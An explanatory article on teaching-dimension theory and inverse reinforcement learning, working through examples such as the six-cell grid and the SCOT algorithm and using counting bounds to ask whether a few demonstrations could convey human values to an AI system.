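# Whether Teaching-Dimension Results Show That AI Can Learn Human Values from Little Data

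## What does a teaching dimension measure, and how could it bear on human values?

The teaching dimension is the number of examples a helpful teacher must show for a learner to single out one hypothesis from a family of candidates. It comes from computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs. Much of learning theory assumes that examples arrive at random, but here the teacher knows the answer and chooses them, which can greatly reduce the number needed. In the 2010s researchers applied the idea to machines that infer a person's goals from demonstrations, and found that a few well-chosen demonstrations were enough in small test problems. This raises the hope that people could also convey human values to AI systems with little data.

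### Teaching sets

A hypothesis, in the basic setting, is a rule that answers yes or no for every item in some fixed collection. The family is the set of rules that the learner considers possible before it sees any data. An example is one item with its correct answer attached, and a hypothesis fits a set of examples when it answers all of them correctly. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of examples that this hypothesis fits and no other member of the family does. Some hypotheses have short teaching sets and others only long ones. The teaching dimension of a family H is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest member:

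TD(H) = max, over all h in H, of the size of the smallest teaching set for h.

The name and this definition come from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992), a report whose journal version appeared in 1995. It builds directly on a model by Goldman, Rivest and Schapire in which a teacher chooses the order of the items and the learner must guess each answer before hearing it. The teaching dimension equals the most mistakes a learner can make in this model when the teacher chooses the best order and the learner's guesses always fit what it has seen. Shinohara and Miyano independently developed the same framework in 1991, and Anthony, Brightwell, Cohen and Shawe-Taylor studied the same quantity for single hypotheses under the name "specification number".

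This definition assumes that the teacher chooses the best possible examples and that the hypothesis is the hardest in the family to teach. A small teaching dimension therefore guarantees that a short list of examples exists for every hypothesis, but not that anyone can find it. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest list is a set-cover problem, because each example rules out some rival hypotheses and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals, comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible number of examples.

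A learner that relies on fit alone also needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension to identify the hardest-to-teach hypothesis, however it gets its data, because any set of examples that singles out a hypothesis is by definition a teaching set. In particular, Goldman and Kearns observe that a learner that chooses which items to ask about needs at least that many questions in the worst case.

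A teacher and a learner could agree beforehand to number the hypotheses and the items, and then use item 17 to signal hypothesis 17 regardless of the item's label. Every hypothesis could then be taught with one example, so counting examples would be meaningless. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring the teaching set to work for every learner that outputs some hypothesis fitting the examples, which means the information has to come from the labels.

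### Three small families

Suppose a pharmacologist has n doses of a drug in increasing order, and knows that every dose below some cut-off fails and every dose from the cut-off upwards works. There are n + 1 places for the cut-off, counting the two extremes where all doses work or none does. A teacher who knows the cut-off shows the highest dose that fails and the lowest dose that works, and no other hypothesis in the family fits both. Two examples do the job whether n is ten or ten million. (At the extremes, one is enough.)

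A learner without a teacher does worse. If it can choose which doses to ask about, it asks about the middle one, discards half of the candidates and repeats, which takes about log₂(n) questions. If examples arrive at random, the learner's uncertainty is the gap between the closest failing and working doses it has seen. That gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so an error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for the continuous version of the problem, where the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For an error of 0.001, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples or about 10 questions, while a teacher needs only 2 examples, even if the permitted error were a thousand times smaller. The gap between random examples and questions is a common example in the field; *Interactive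 Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to show an exponential advantage for learners that ask questions.

If the answers can follow any pattern, the family contains all 2ⁿ possible yes/no labellings of n points. The teacher must then show all n points, because the answer at one point carries no information about the answer at any other. If the teacher leaves out a point, two hypotheses remain that agree on everything shown and differ at that point. A teacher of thresholds needs far fewer examples because the learner can use the structure of the family to infer the answers at the points not shown.

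A small family of hypotheses can still be hard to teach, as a third example shows. A factory has n machines and at most one is faulty, so the hypotheses are "machine 1 is faulty", "machine 2 is faulty" and so on, plus "none is faulty". *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) works through the mathematical version, in which the hypotheses are the n single-point sets and the empty set. To teach that machine 7 is faulty, the teacher shows machine 7. To teach that none is faulty, the teacher has to show every machine, since after n − 1 working ones the last might still be faulty. The teaching dimension is therefore n, even though every other hypothesis needs only one example.

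| Family on n points | Members | Teaching dimension | Questions if the learner asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | n + 1 | 2 | about log₂(n) |
| All yes/no labellings | 2ⁿ | n | n |
| Single points and the empty set | n + 1 | n | n |

The thresholds and the faulty machines have the same number of members. Both also have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 1, the standard measure of how many random examples are needed to learn a family. Yet the thresholds take 2 taught examples and the machines take n. Goldman and Kearns use a mirror image of the machine family to show that n is the maximum for a family of this size, because one example per rival always suffices. They also prove that whenever a family reaches the maximum for its size, removing one hypothesis lowers its teaching dimension to 1. In the factory, that hypothesis is "none is faulty". The teaching dimension can therefore rise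 from 1 to the maximum when the learner considers a single extra possibility.

It can vary just as much with how the learner interprets the examples. In *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) point out that a learner who expects help could take one working machine as proof that none is faulty, because a helpful teacher would otherwise have pointed to the faulty one. The classical definition does not allow this inference. They define new measures that do, some of which are far smaller than the teaching dimension.

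A mismatch can also make a good example fail. Zhu and colleagues consider teaching a learner the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough if the learner uses ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, a common variant, shrinks its estimate towards zero, so it produces too shallow a line from the same point. The teacher can still succeed with one point, but must move it off the true line by an amount that depends on how strongly the learner shrinks its estimate.

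### From labels to rewards

Human goals are rarely a matter of yes/no labels. They are usually formalized within a decision problem that unfolds over time, such as a commuter's drive to work. The environment consists of the junctions (the states), the turns available at each (the actions), where each turn leads (the transition rules) and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. The reward function scores what happens on the drive. If the commuter dislikes spending time on the road and driving past a primary school when children are arriving, it might subtract t points for each minute and s points for passing the school. A policy specifies which turn to take at every junction. A demonstration is behaviour that the learner watches. Here it is one whole trip, called a trajectory, but in other work it is a single action in a single state.

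Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as a motivating example, since few drivers could write down how they trade off everything they care about on the road. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights the learner doesn't know. In the commuter example, the features are minutes and school passes.

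If we ignore the discount factor, the inference is simple arithmetic. Let t be the weight on each minute of travel and s the weight on passing the school. One morning the commuter takes a 12-minute detour instead of an 8-minute route past the school. If that choice was optimal, then 12t ≤ 8t + s, so s is at least 4t, and avoiding the school is worth at least four minutes. This is a half-space constraint, a linear inequality on the weights that follows from preferring one action to another. Another morning, starting from a friend's house, the commuter drives past the school because the detour would add ten minutes. If that choice was also optimal, s is at most 10t. Together, the two trips show that avoiding the school is worth between four and ten minutes to the commuter, much as two doses bracket a cut-off.

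More trips may never narrow the bracket. If no choice on this road map involves a detour of four to ten extra minutes, every rate in that range produces the same turn at every junction, so further trips on the same roads would add nothing. Ng and Russell identify this as a central difficulty of IRL, because a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call this set the consistent reward set of a policy. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every route is equally good.

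A teacher therefore cannot isolate exactly one reward, so the definition of a teaching set has to change. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which the learner infers a reward that leads to a policy scoring as well as the teacher's own, or nearly as well, under the teacher's reward. The demonstrations don't have to distinguish between rewards that produce equally good behaviour. The resulting sets were small. In random grid worlds with 81 squares and eight features, their algorithm selected about 17 individual state-action pairs on average, which was enough for the learner to behave almost entirely correctly.

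### The step to human values

Much of the technical literature also represents human values as reward functions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. They cite Goldman and Kearns's work as earlier research on optimal teaching, and in their game the human has a reason to teach because the robot's mistakes reduce the human's reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues define a robot as exactly aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under that person's reward. They construct a "driver's test" that checks for alignment with few questions, provided that the robot is rational and shares the person's reward features. Checking is easier than teaching, but it has a similar aim of getting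 a great deal of assurance from a small amount of well-chosen data.

The framework also applies to present-day language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem whose states are the texts so far and whose actions are the next tokens (words or pieces of words). The transition rules are known, since each token is added to the end of the text. The reward is unknown, and developers have to infer it from human data. How much data they need is therefore a practical question, whether or not a model's earlier training on much of the internet reduces the amount.

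Together, these pieces suggest an argument. A helpful teacher can specify a reward with a few demonstrations, and a person's values are a reward, so a helpful person could convey their values to an AI system with a few demonstrations. This goes well beyond what Brown and Niekum set out to show, since they pose the problem for one specific task at a time. The conclusion about values follows from their kind of result only if four premises hold.

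1. A person's values are a reward function, and it belongs to a family that the learner already knows and that is easy to teach. Brown and Niekum use the linear reward family, which contains every weighted sum of a fixed list of features.

2. The teacher finds a teaching set close to the smallest possible and shows it without error. This requires the teacher to know the target reward and which rival rewards the learner still has to rule out. The guarantee that Brown and Niekum prove for their algorithm holds for error-free demonstrations.

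3. The learner draws exactly the inferences on which the theorem rests. In the basic case, it concludes from each demonstrated action that no alternative in that state was better, and it concludes nothing from the demonstrations that the teacher chose not to give.

4. Matching the teacher's behaviour in the environment where the teaching took place is enough. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, note that earlier work on teaching rewards has largely kept to a single environment with fixed dynamics, so that a count from that work is a count for one set of roads.

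## How few demonstrations can teach a reward function?

In some small navigation problems, one well-chosen trajectory is enough to learn everything that the optimal policy can reveal about the reward. These results are the most encouraging in the field, and they all assume a linear reward, so learning the reward means learning one weight per feature. Each demonstrated action rules out some combinations of weights, and a few actions often rule out all the combinations that the full set would.

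### From a choice to an inequality

Suppose a robot starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the teacher's policy, meeting features such as squares of road or grass along the way. The feature count μ(s,a) is a list of how often the robot meets each feature, averaged over any chance in the transitions, with later meetings counting for less according to the discount factor. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot's expected total discounted reward is w·μ(s,a), where w is the list of weights.

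A teacher who acts optimally takes action a in state s only if no alternative b would have been better. For every b, then,

w·μ(s,a) ≥ w·μ(s,b), which is the same as w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is the general form of the half-space constraint from the commuter's detour. The feature counts depend on the environment and the policy but not on the weights, so the inequality is linear in w. If we plot each reward as a point whose coordinates are its weights, the inequality keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

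Ng and Russell worked out this inequality in 2000. The points that satisfy it for every state and every alternative action make up the consistent reward set, which is a cone with its tip at the origin because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference. A demonstration supplies only the inequalities for the states it passes through, so the rewards that fit it form a wider cone that contains the consistent reward set. The teacher wants a short list of demonstrations that narrows the wider cone until the two coincide.

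### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the exit, where the task ends. The top middle cell is grey, and the other five, including the exit, are white. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward has two weights, w0 for each white cell and w1 for the grey one.

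The teacher's policy avoids the grey cell. From the top right, the robot goes down, left along the bottom row and up to the exit, although the direct route is two steps shorter. The two routes are worth:

- detour: w0 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561)
- direct: w0 + 0.9·w1 + 0.81·w0

If the detour is optimal, the first amount is at least as large as the second. Subtracting the terms they share and dividing by 0.9 leaves w1 ≤ 2.539·w0. The other constraint is w0 ≤ 0, since a robot that gained points from white cells would do better never to leave them. Brown and Niekum find that these two inequalities imply all the others, for every cell and every move. So if the robot loses 1 point for a white cell, it loses at least 2.539 for the grey cell. That loss could be 3 points or 300 without changing the policy.

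One trajectory from the top right supplies both constraints. One from the bottom right supplies less, because the robot can reach the exit from there by two routes of equal length, along the bottom row or up through the grey cell. Taking the white route shows only that grey is no better than white, or w1 ≤ w0. A learner could then settle on a penalty of 1 for white and 1.5 for grey. Placed in the top right, it would drive straight through the grey cell, for a penalty of 3.16 under those values against 4.10 for the detour. Only the starting cell differed between the two demonstrations, since the teacher followed the same policy and gave one trajectory each time.

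With two weights, the cone is a wedge in the plane. A wedge has two edges, so two well-chosen actions can determine it, however many cells the grid has. With three or more weights, the cone can have any number of faces, and each face has to come from some demonstration.

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that the learner can build these inequalities only if it knows the teacher's policy or can sample from it, because μ(s,b) depends on what the teacher would have done after b. In the six-cell grid, a learner that knows the policy can get both constraints from the first move from the top right, since bumping into the wall instead would have added one more white cell to the same trip. A learner that doesn't know the policy has to work out the best continuation separately for each candidate reward. For this learner, the first move also fits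 a teacher who likes white cells and intends to keep moving over them forever. Only the last step, into the exit, rules this out, so the learner can still learn the reward from the whole trajectory but not from the first move alone.

Lopes and Melo propose a learner that avoids the problem. It looks for long-run values of the states such that the demonstrated action leads somewhere better, by a fixed margin, than any alternative. In one of their examples, with five states and two actions, the shortest sufficient demonstration has two state-action pairs. If the teacher shows only one of them, the learner infers a reward that is the same in four of the five states, which makes both actions equally good in the first state.

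### Shrinking the volume of possible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. It treats the learner's uncertainty as a volume. To estimate this volume, the algorithm samples random weight vectors from a box and computes the fraction that satisfy every constraint so far. It then adds the trajectory that reduces this fraction the most, and repeats until the fraction falls below a threshold.

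They tested the algorithm on two maps with three features each. On the first map, the robot had to reach a star across two kinds of terrain. In one task both terrains carried the same penalty, and in the other the dark terrain carried a larger one. By the algorithm's criterion, a single trajectory was enough for each task, and both trajectories started where two routes were almost equally good. When the dark terrain had the larger penalty, the best starting point was one where the long way round was only slightly better than the short cut. A demonstration from there shows roughly how bad the dark terrain is, while one that starts far from any close decision shows very little. The second map had two goals, and one trajectory was not enough there, because a robot that heads for one goal might just be avoiding the other.

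Cakmak and Lopes compared these choices with optimal trajectories from random starting points. To reach similar performance, the learner needed about 16 times as many random trajectories on the first map and about 8 times as many on the second. This is partly because these maps have few close decisions, so most demonstrations from random starts teach the learner little.

Brown and Niekum traced a flaw in the method to its use of volume. If two actions, a and b, are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the first demonstration implies that a is at least as good as b, and the second implies the reverse. Together they force an exact equality between two weighted sums. The rewards that satisfy this equality lie on a flat slice of the space, which has zero volume however far it extends, so the algorithm measures no remaining uncertainty and stops. In one of Brown and Niekum's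 examples, it stopped before the demonstrations had shown anything about the relative rewards of the red and grey cells, or what to do in the top right corner.

The volume is also hard to estimate. As the number of features grows, the cone fills less of the box, until random points almost never land in it and the estimated volume reaches zero too early. Computing the volume exactly is intractable in general. The threshold is hard to set too, because a small volume of remaining rewards doesn't guarantee that they all lead to good behaviour.

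### Covering the constraints one by one

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), takes the environment and the true reward as inputs. It lists the constraints that define the consistent reward set, then looks for a few demonstrations that together supply them all, without computing volumes.

1. Compute the optimal policy, and from it the feature counts for every state and action.

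2. Write down the half-space constraint for every state, optimal action and alternative.

3. Remove the redundant constraints. For each one, a linear program checks whether the others already imply it, and if so the algorithm deletes it.

4. Simulate the optimal policy from each possible starting state, and note which of the surviving constraints each trajectory supplies. If the policy chooses at random between tied actions, simulate several trajectories from each start.

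5. Pick the trajectory that supplies the most missing constraints, and repeat until none are missing.

In the six-cell grid, the third step leaves two constraints. The trajectory from the top right supplies both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration. The search takes little computation because it solves for an optimal policy once and never runs the learner. A brute-force search would have to consider every possible set of demonstrations and run IRL on each.

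### The test on random grids

Brown and Niekum's average of about 17 state-action pairs comes from comparing the methods on 20 random 9 by 9 grids, with eight features and a discount factor of 0.95. The learner used Bayesian IRL, which scores each candidate reward by how good the demonstrated actions would be under that reward if optimal behaviour followed them, so it didn't need to know the teacher's policy in advance. Brown and Niekum took the reward with the highest likelihood, computed its optimal policy and counted the squares where that policy chose an action that wasn't optimal under the true reward. Policy loss is how much less reward the learner's policy earns than the teacher's.

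| Method | State-action pairs | Wrong actions | Policy loss | Time to choose pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
| SCOT without removing redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 seconds |
| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | none |
| Volume method, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 44.1% | 1.722 | 4 minutes |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |

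The learner went wrong on about half a square per grid with SCOT's choices, and on about eight with a similar number of random pairs. (The random teacher made 20 draws, and 17.7 is about the number of different squares one would expect after repeats.) The volume method used the fewest demonstrations, but only because it stopped before it had taught the task. More samples helped but took much more computing time. These figures are for a version of the method in which Brown and Niekum replaced the original threshold with their own rule, which was to stop when no further demonstration reduced the estimated volume.

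The random teacher demonstrated only 17 squares, about a fifth of the grid, yet its learner acted correctly on about 90% of all squares, and most of its mistakes lost little reward. If the right action on each square were independent of the others, as in the family of all yes/no labellings, the learner would have to guess on the remaining 63 or so squares. The linear reward family, with its eight known features, is therefore the main reason so few demonstrations were enough in this test. Choosing the demonstrations well removes most of the remaining errors. The test doesn't show how many random pairs would have matched SCOT's accuracy, so we can't calculate a ratio like the 16 and 8 that Cakmak and Lopes found.

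The number of demonstrations also grows with the number of features. On 6 by 6 grids, with a teacher who always broke ties between actions the same way, SCOT selected more demonstrations as Brown and Niekum added features. The number selected by the volume method levelled off and even fell slightly. This teacher never demonstrated two tied actions in one state, so the method probably levelled off because volumes are hard to estimate in many dimensions.

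In another experiment, the learner chose its own questions. On 100 random grids with 10 features, it picked a starting square and received an optimal trajectory of 20 steps from there. Brown and Niekum used SCOT's sequence of demonstrations to approximate the best possible questions. A learner that asked about the squares where it was most unsure which action to take ended up doing no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked where its current best guess risked the largest loss came close to SCOT. In problems like these, a learner that chooses its questions well can get much of the benefit of a teacher who knows the answer.

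### Demonstrations and comparisons

A teacher might also convey a reward without demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback, with five queries of each, on one small grid with two features: demonstrated trajectories, comparisons between two trajectories, corrections of a robot's trajectory, and emergency stops. Demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible rewards. An optimal trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start, so demonstrating one yields many constraints on the reward, while a query of any other kind yields one.

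The order changes when feedback is unlimited. Larian and colleagues prove that all possible comparisons together leave a strictly smaller set of reward functions than all possible demonstrations do. This is because comparisons can also rank two bad options, while demonstrations only show what is best.

Suppose the true costs in the six-cell grid are 1 for white and 4 for grey. However many demonstrations the teacher gives, they fit any grey cost from 2.539 upwards. The teacher could instead compare the direct route through the grey cell with deliberately wasteful detours, in which the robot bumps into the wall a few times before setting off. The detour is still better with two bumps but worse with three, so the grey cost must be between about 3.79 and 4.32. Demonstrations on this grid can't narrow the cost this far, because the teacher demonstrates only optimal routes and neither detour is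 optimal.

The extra precision doesn't change the optimal policy on the six cells, but it is useful in other layouts, where the ratio between the two costs might determine the route.

### Rewards on the edge

The set of consistent rewards includes its boundary, and some rewards there permit bad behaviour. In the six-cell grid, the reward with w0 = 0 and w1 = −1 satisfies both inequalities. The teacher's policy is optimal under this reward, but so is circling the white cells forever, because white cells carry no penalty. If their true reward is negative, a robot that circles them loses more with every step. The all-zero reward is worse, because it makes every policy optimal. On the other edge, where w1 is exactly 2.539 times w0, taking the detour and crossing the grey cell are equally good.

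This affects Brown and Niekum's proposition that any reward in the consistent set leads to a policy as good as the teacher's, unless the reward is constant across all states. The reward that is zero in white cells and negative in the grey cell isn't constant, so it is a counterexample unless the learner happens to break ties as the teacher would.

In their later work on verification, Brown and colleagues use the same grid to point out the problem, and repair it by making the inequalities strict. For every state, every optimal action a and every suboptimal action b, they require

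w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0.

If these inequalities hold for the robot's weights, no departure from the teacher's policy improves on it under the robot's reward, so the teacher's policy is optimal for the robot too. Every action that is suboptimal for the teacher is also strictly worse for the robot, so no optimal policy for the robot takes one. In the six-cell grid, the repaired conditions are w0 < 0 and w1 < 2.539·w0.

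The repair was designed for testing a robot, where the tester knows which actions are tied, but a learner watching demonstrations doesn't know this. If the learner assumes every demonstrated action is strictly better than all the alternatives, it will draw a false conclusion wherever the teacher was indifferent. The teacher would have to point out the ties, or the learner would have to allow for the possibility of ties.

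In practice the edge matters little for many learners, because it has zero volume and a learner that samples its weights at random will almost never land on it. A learner that favours rewards with many zero weights might land there. The strict inequalities are mainly needed for guarantees, and a few of them can be enough. Brown and colleagues apply them to a grid in which a robot must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot that shares the tester's features. One checks that the robot would rather finish than cross more land, and the other that it prefers land to water.

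### How close SCOT comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. This can't be right as stated, because the algorithm minimizes a count, and no method can succeed with 63% of the smallest number that suffices. The intended reading, that SCOT uses at most some constant multiple of the minimum, doesn't follow from the results they cite.

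*Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (Young, 2008) shows that the factor belongs to a related problem. If the number of sets is fixed in advance and the aim is to cover as many items as possible, a greedy choice covers at least 63% of what the best choice would. Cakmak and Lopes worked on a problem close to this one, and their version of the guarantee makes sense if it applies to the volume of rewards that a fixed number of demonstrations rules out.

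SCOT's task is to cover every item with as few sets as possible. The greedy method for this problem uses at most H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum number of sets, where k is the number of items in the largest set. H(k) is roughly the natural logarithm of k, which matches the logarithmic factor that Goldman and Kearns gave for teaching sets.

Young's proof gives each of the greedy teacher's demonstrations a weight of 1, divided equally among the constraints that it newly supplies. If i constraints from a demonstration in the best possible list are still missing, the greedy teacher could choose that demonstration and give each of them a weight of at most 1/i. Whatever it does choose therefore gives each new constraint no more than that. As the number of missing constraints from that demonstration falls from k to zero, their weights add up to at most 1/k + … + 1/2 + 1. Summing these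 totals over the best list gives the bound.

No efficient algorithm can do much better on set-cover problems in general, unless P = NP. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that getting within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the minimum is NP-hard for every ε above zero, where n is the number of items to cover. The geometry of half-space constraints might make them easier to cover, and Young notes that better methods exist for some structured cases. But Brown and Niekum's proof uses only general properties of set cover, so it supports only the logarithmic guarantee.

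The correction is small for short demonstrations. If the 9 by 9 grids allow four moves per square, as the six-cell grid does, a state-action pair compares one move with three others and supplies at most three constraints. The greedy list is then at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, times as long as the shortest possible list. SCOT's average of 17.2 pairs would then mean that the shortest lists supplying every constraint averaged at least 9.4 pairs. Long trajectories can each supply many more constraints, so their guarantee is weaker. With 100 constraints per trajectory, the greedy list could in principle be about five times as long as necessary.

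## What does a small number of demonstrations leave out of the count?

A count of demonstrations leaves out how much information each one carries and how much work it takes to choose it. SCOT selected about 17 state-action pairs on the 9 by 9 grids, but there is little to learn on a grid that small, and SCOT could choose so well only because it started from the true reward.

### The size of an example

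In the drug-dose problem, two examples are enough to identify the cut-off even among ten million doses, but specifying the dose in each example takes the teacher about 23 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. A learner that chooses its own questions needs about 23 of them and gets one bit from each answer. The teacher uses fewer examples mainly because each one contains more information.

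Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a teacher conveys a flat boundary in a space with d dimensions to a support vector machine. This learner places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so two points that mirror each other across the true boundary are enough, however large d is. But each point has d coordinates, so in 1,000 dimensions the two examples contain 2,000 numbers, about twice as many as it takes to specify the boundary.

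Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, propose counting the bits in the examples rather than the number of examples. They study learners that infer a computer program from its inputs and outputs. If a program ignores its input and always prints the same long text, one example can be enough to teach it, but that example contains the whole text. They prove that programs with a teaching dimension of 1 can require arbitrarily large examples.

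The number of demonstrations needed to teach a reward also depends on the unit of counting. Brown and Niekum allow either state-action pairs or trajectories to be counted. The detour that teaches the six-cell grid is therefore one demonstration if the unit is a trajectory, and four if it is a state-action pair.

### A minimum that no teacher can beat

Suppose each demonstration is one of M possibilities. A list of m demonstrations can then take at most M × M × … × M = Mᵐ forms. A learner that follows fixed rules reaches the same conclusion every time it sees the same list, so it can reach at most Mᵐ different conclusions. If it has to be able to single out any of N hypotheses, Mᵐ must be at least N. Taking logarithms gives

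m ≥ log N / log M.

Here N needs to include only the hypotheses the learner has to tell apart. If two sets of values lead to equally good behaviour everywhere that matters, they count as one hypothesis.

Suppose it takes 3,000 bits to specify a person's values, about as much as 375 characters of plain text. Then N is 2³⁰⁰⁰. The teacher demonstrates trajectories of 20 steps, with four actions at each step and 100 possible starting points. If each action has a predictable result, there are 100 × 4²⁰ possible trajectories, so one trajectory carries at most 6.6 + 40 = 46.6 bits. Since 3,000 / 46.6 is about 64.4, the teacher needs at least 65 trajectories.

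The number of demonstrations needed would probably be much higher than 65. That number would be enough only if nearly every possible trajectory were the right one to show for some set of values, and if the environments were rich enough for different values to produce different behaviour. A robot heading for a goal rarely doubles back, so most of the 4²⁰ action sequences would never occur.

A prearranged code could get close to the minimum by using 65 trajectories to spell out the number of the right set of values on an agreed list. Theorists, including Goldman and Kearns, forbid such codes because the learner would only be decoding a message. A code wouldn't help with values anyway, since somebody would first have to list every possible set and the person would have to find their own on the list.

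Teaching is hard to distinguish precisely from coding. *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) points out that any learner could be said to decode its examples, which is one reason the field has no agreed definition of a coding trick. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) lists several proposed rules against such tricks. The most widely used, from Goldman and Mathias (1996), requires the learner to keep the right answer if it receives extra examples that are also consistent with that answer.

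Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the most economical way of teaching under this rule. For two points, a and b, with any pattern of yes/no labels, one example is enough:

- "a is no" means that both are no.
- "b is no" means that only a is yes.
- "b is yes" means that only b is yes.
- "a is yes" means that both are yes.

Every label is true, and a learner that later sees the other label has no reason to revise its conclusion. If 100 points are treated as 50 such pairs, teaching takes 50 examples, compared with 100 under the classical definition. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove a version of the counting bound for their model, which gives a minimum of 24 for this family. So even a learner that makes the most of its teacher's help needs about twice that minimum.

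The logarithm of N also appears when demonstrations arrive at random. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Fano's inequality, which caps how reliably anyone can identify one of N possibilities from limited information. The paper constructs a family of problems with n states in which a learner needs on the order of n log n samples.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that knows a list of N possible rewards and sees one response to each of a series of random prompts. For the hardest lists, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to log N divided by the permitted error, even if every response is optimal. If picking out one reward from the list takes 3,000 bits and the permitted error is 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the learner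 needs roughly 200,000 responses, ignoring constant factors. A good teacher can greatly reduce this number but still has to supply the 3,000 bits.

### How many bits do values take?

The figure of 3,000 bits is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a thesis called "complexity of value", which holds that an AI's preferences would need to contain a lot of data for it to do the right things without consulting people further. An AI that keeps watching people could get some of this data later, but the demonstrations would then have to supply it.

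A forum post, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, roughly estimates how much information it takes to describe human values. It bases the low end on the books a zookeeper might need to keep a species healthy, and the high end on a library of 100 long books on each of 100 subjects. The range is about 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. At 46.6 bits per trajectory, even the low end would take at least 17 million trajectories.

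This estimate probably overstates what demonstrations have to convey. Much of what the post counts is medicine, ergonomics and other factual knowledge, which an AI could get from existing text. The post also argues that most of the material is of secondary importance, so an AI could get some of it wrong without disaster. If so, N in the counting bound should be much smaller, but still too large for a handful of short trajectories to be enough unless the AI already knows most of the rest.

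Examples can also be shorter than what they teach. Telle and colleagues taught programs in a language with seven instructions to a learner that always chose the shortest program that fitted the examples. The examples were usually shorter than the programs. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because short examples can identify only a limited number of programs. In one experiment, 17,252 sets of examples identified 5,062 different programs. Short examples are enough to teach hypotheses that the learner already favours, but the rest need longer ones.

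### Why small grids need so few demonstrations

A 9 by 9 grid has 81 squares, and a deterministic policy chooses one of four actions on each. There are therefore at most 4⁸¹ policies, which is 2¹⁶². However complicated the teacher's values are, the complete policy reveals at most 162 bits about them, or about 20 characters' worth of text. (If the policy also shows which actions are tied, there are 15 possible sets of best actions per square, and the limit rises to about 316 bits.)

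If the teacher's values took 3,000 bits to specify, the learner would still lack at least 2,838 of those bits after seeing the right action on every square of the grid. The teacher would need at least 18 more such grids to convey the rest, even if it demonstrated the whole policy on each and no two grids revealed the same information.

SCOT therefore does reduce the number of actions a robot needs to see on a small problem. The 17 actions are enough for a robot that will only ever work on that grid, because the missing bits don't affect what it should do there. But the experiment can't show that 17 actions would convey something as large as a person's values, since even all 81 couldn't.

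### A teacher who already knows the reward

SCOT takes the true reward weights as input. Using it to convey values therefore looks circular, since a teacher who had the weights could send them directly. For the 9 by 9 grids, eight weights at 16 bits each take 128 bits. Naming a square and an action takes about 8.3 bits, so 17 demonstrated actions take about 142 bits, slightly more than the weights themselves.

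The assumption is standard in the field. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) describes its teacher as "almost omnipotent". This teacher knows the target, the hypotheses the learner considers and what the learner would conclude from any data, but can communicate only through examples.

Zhu and colleagues reply that a teacher may have no way to communicate except through examples. A geologist can't transfer the ability to classify rocks directly into a student's mind, and shows the student samples instead. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through can only send it emails. This reply is less convincing for an AI system whose designers can set its reward directly.

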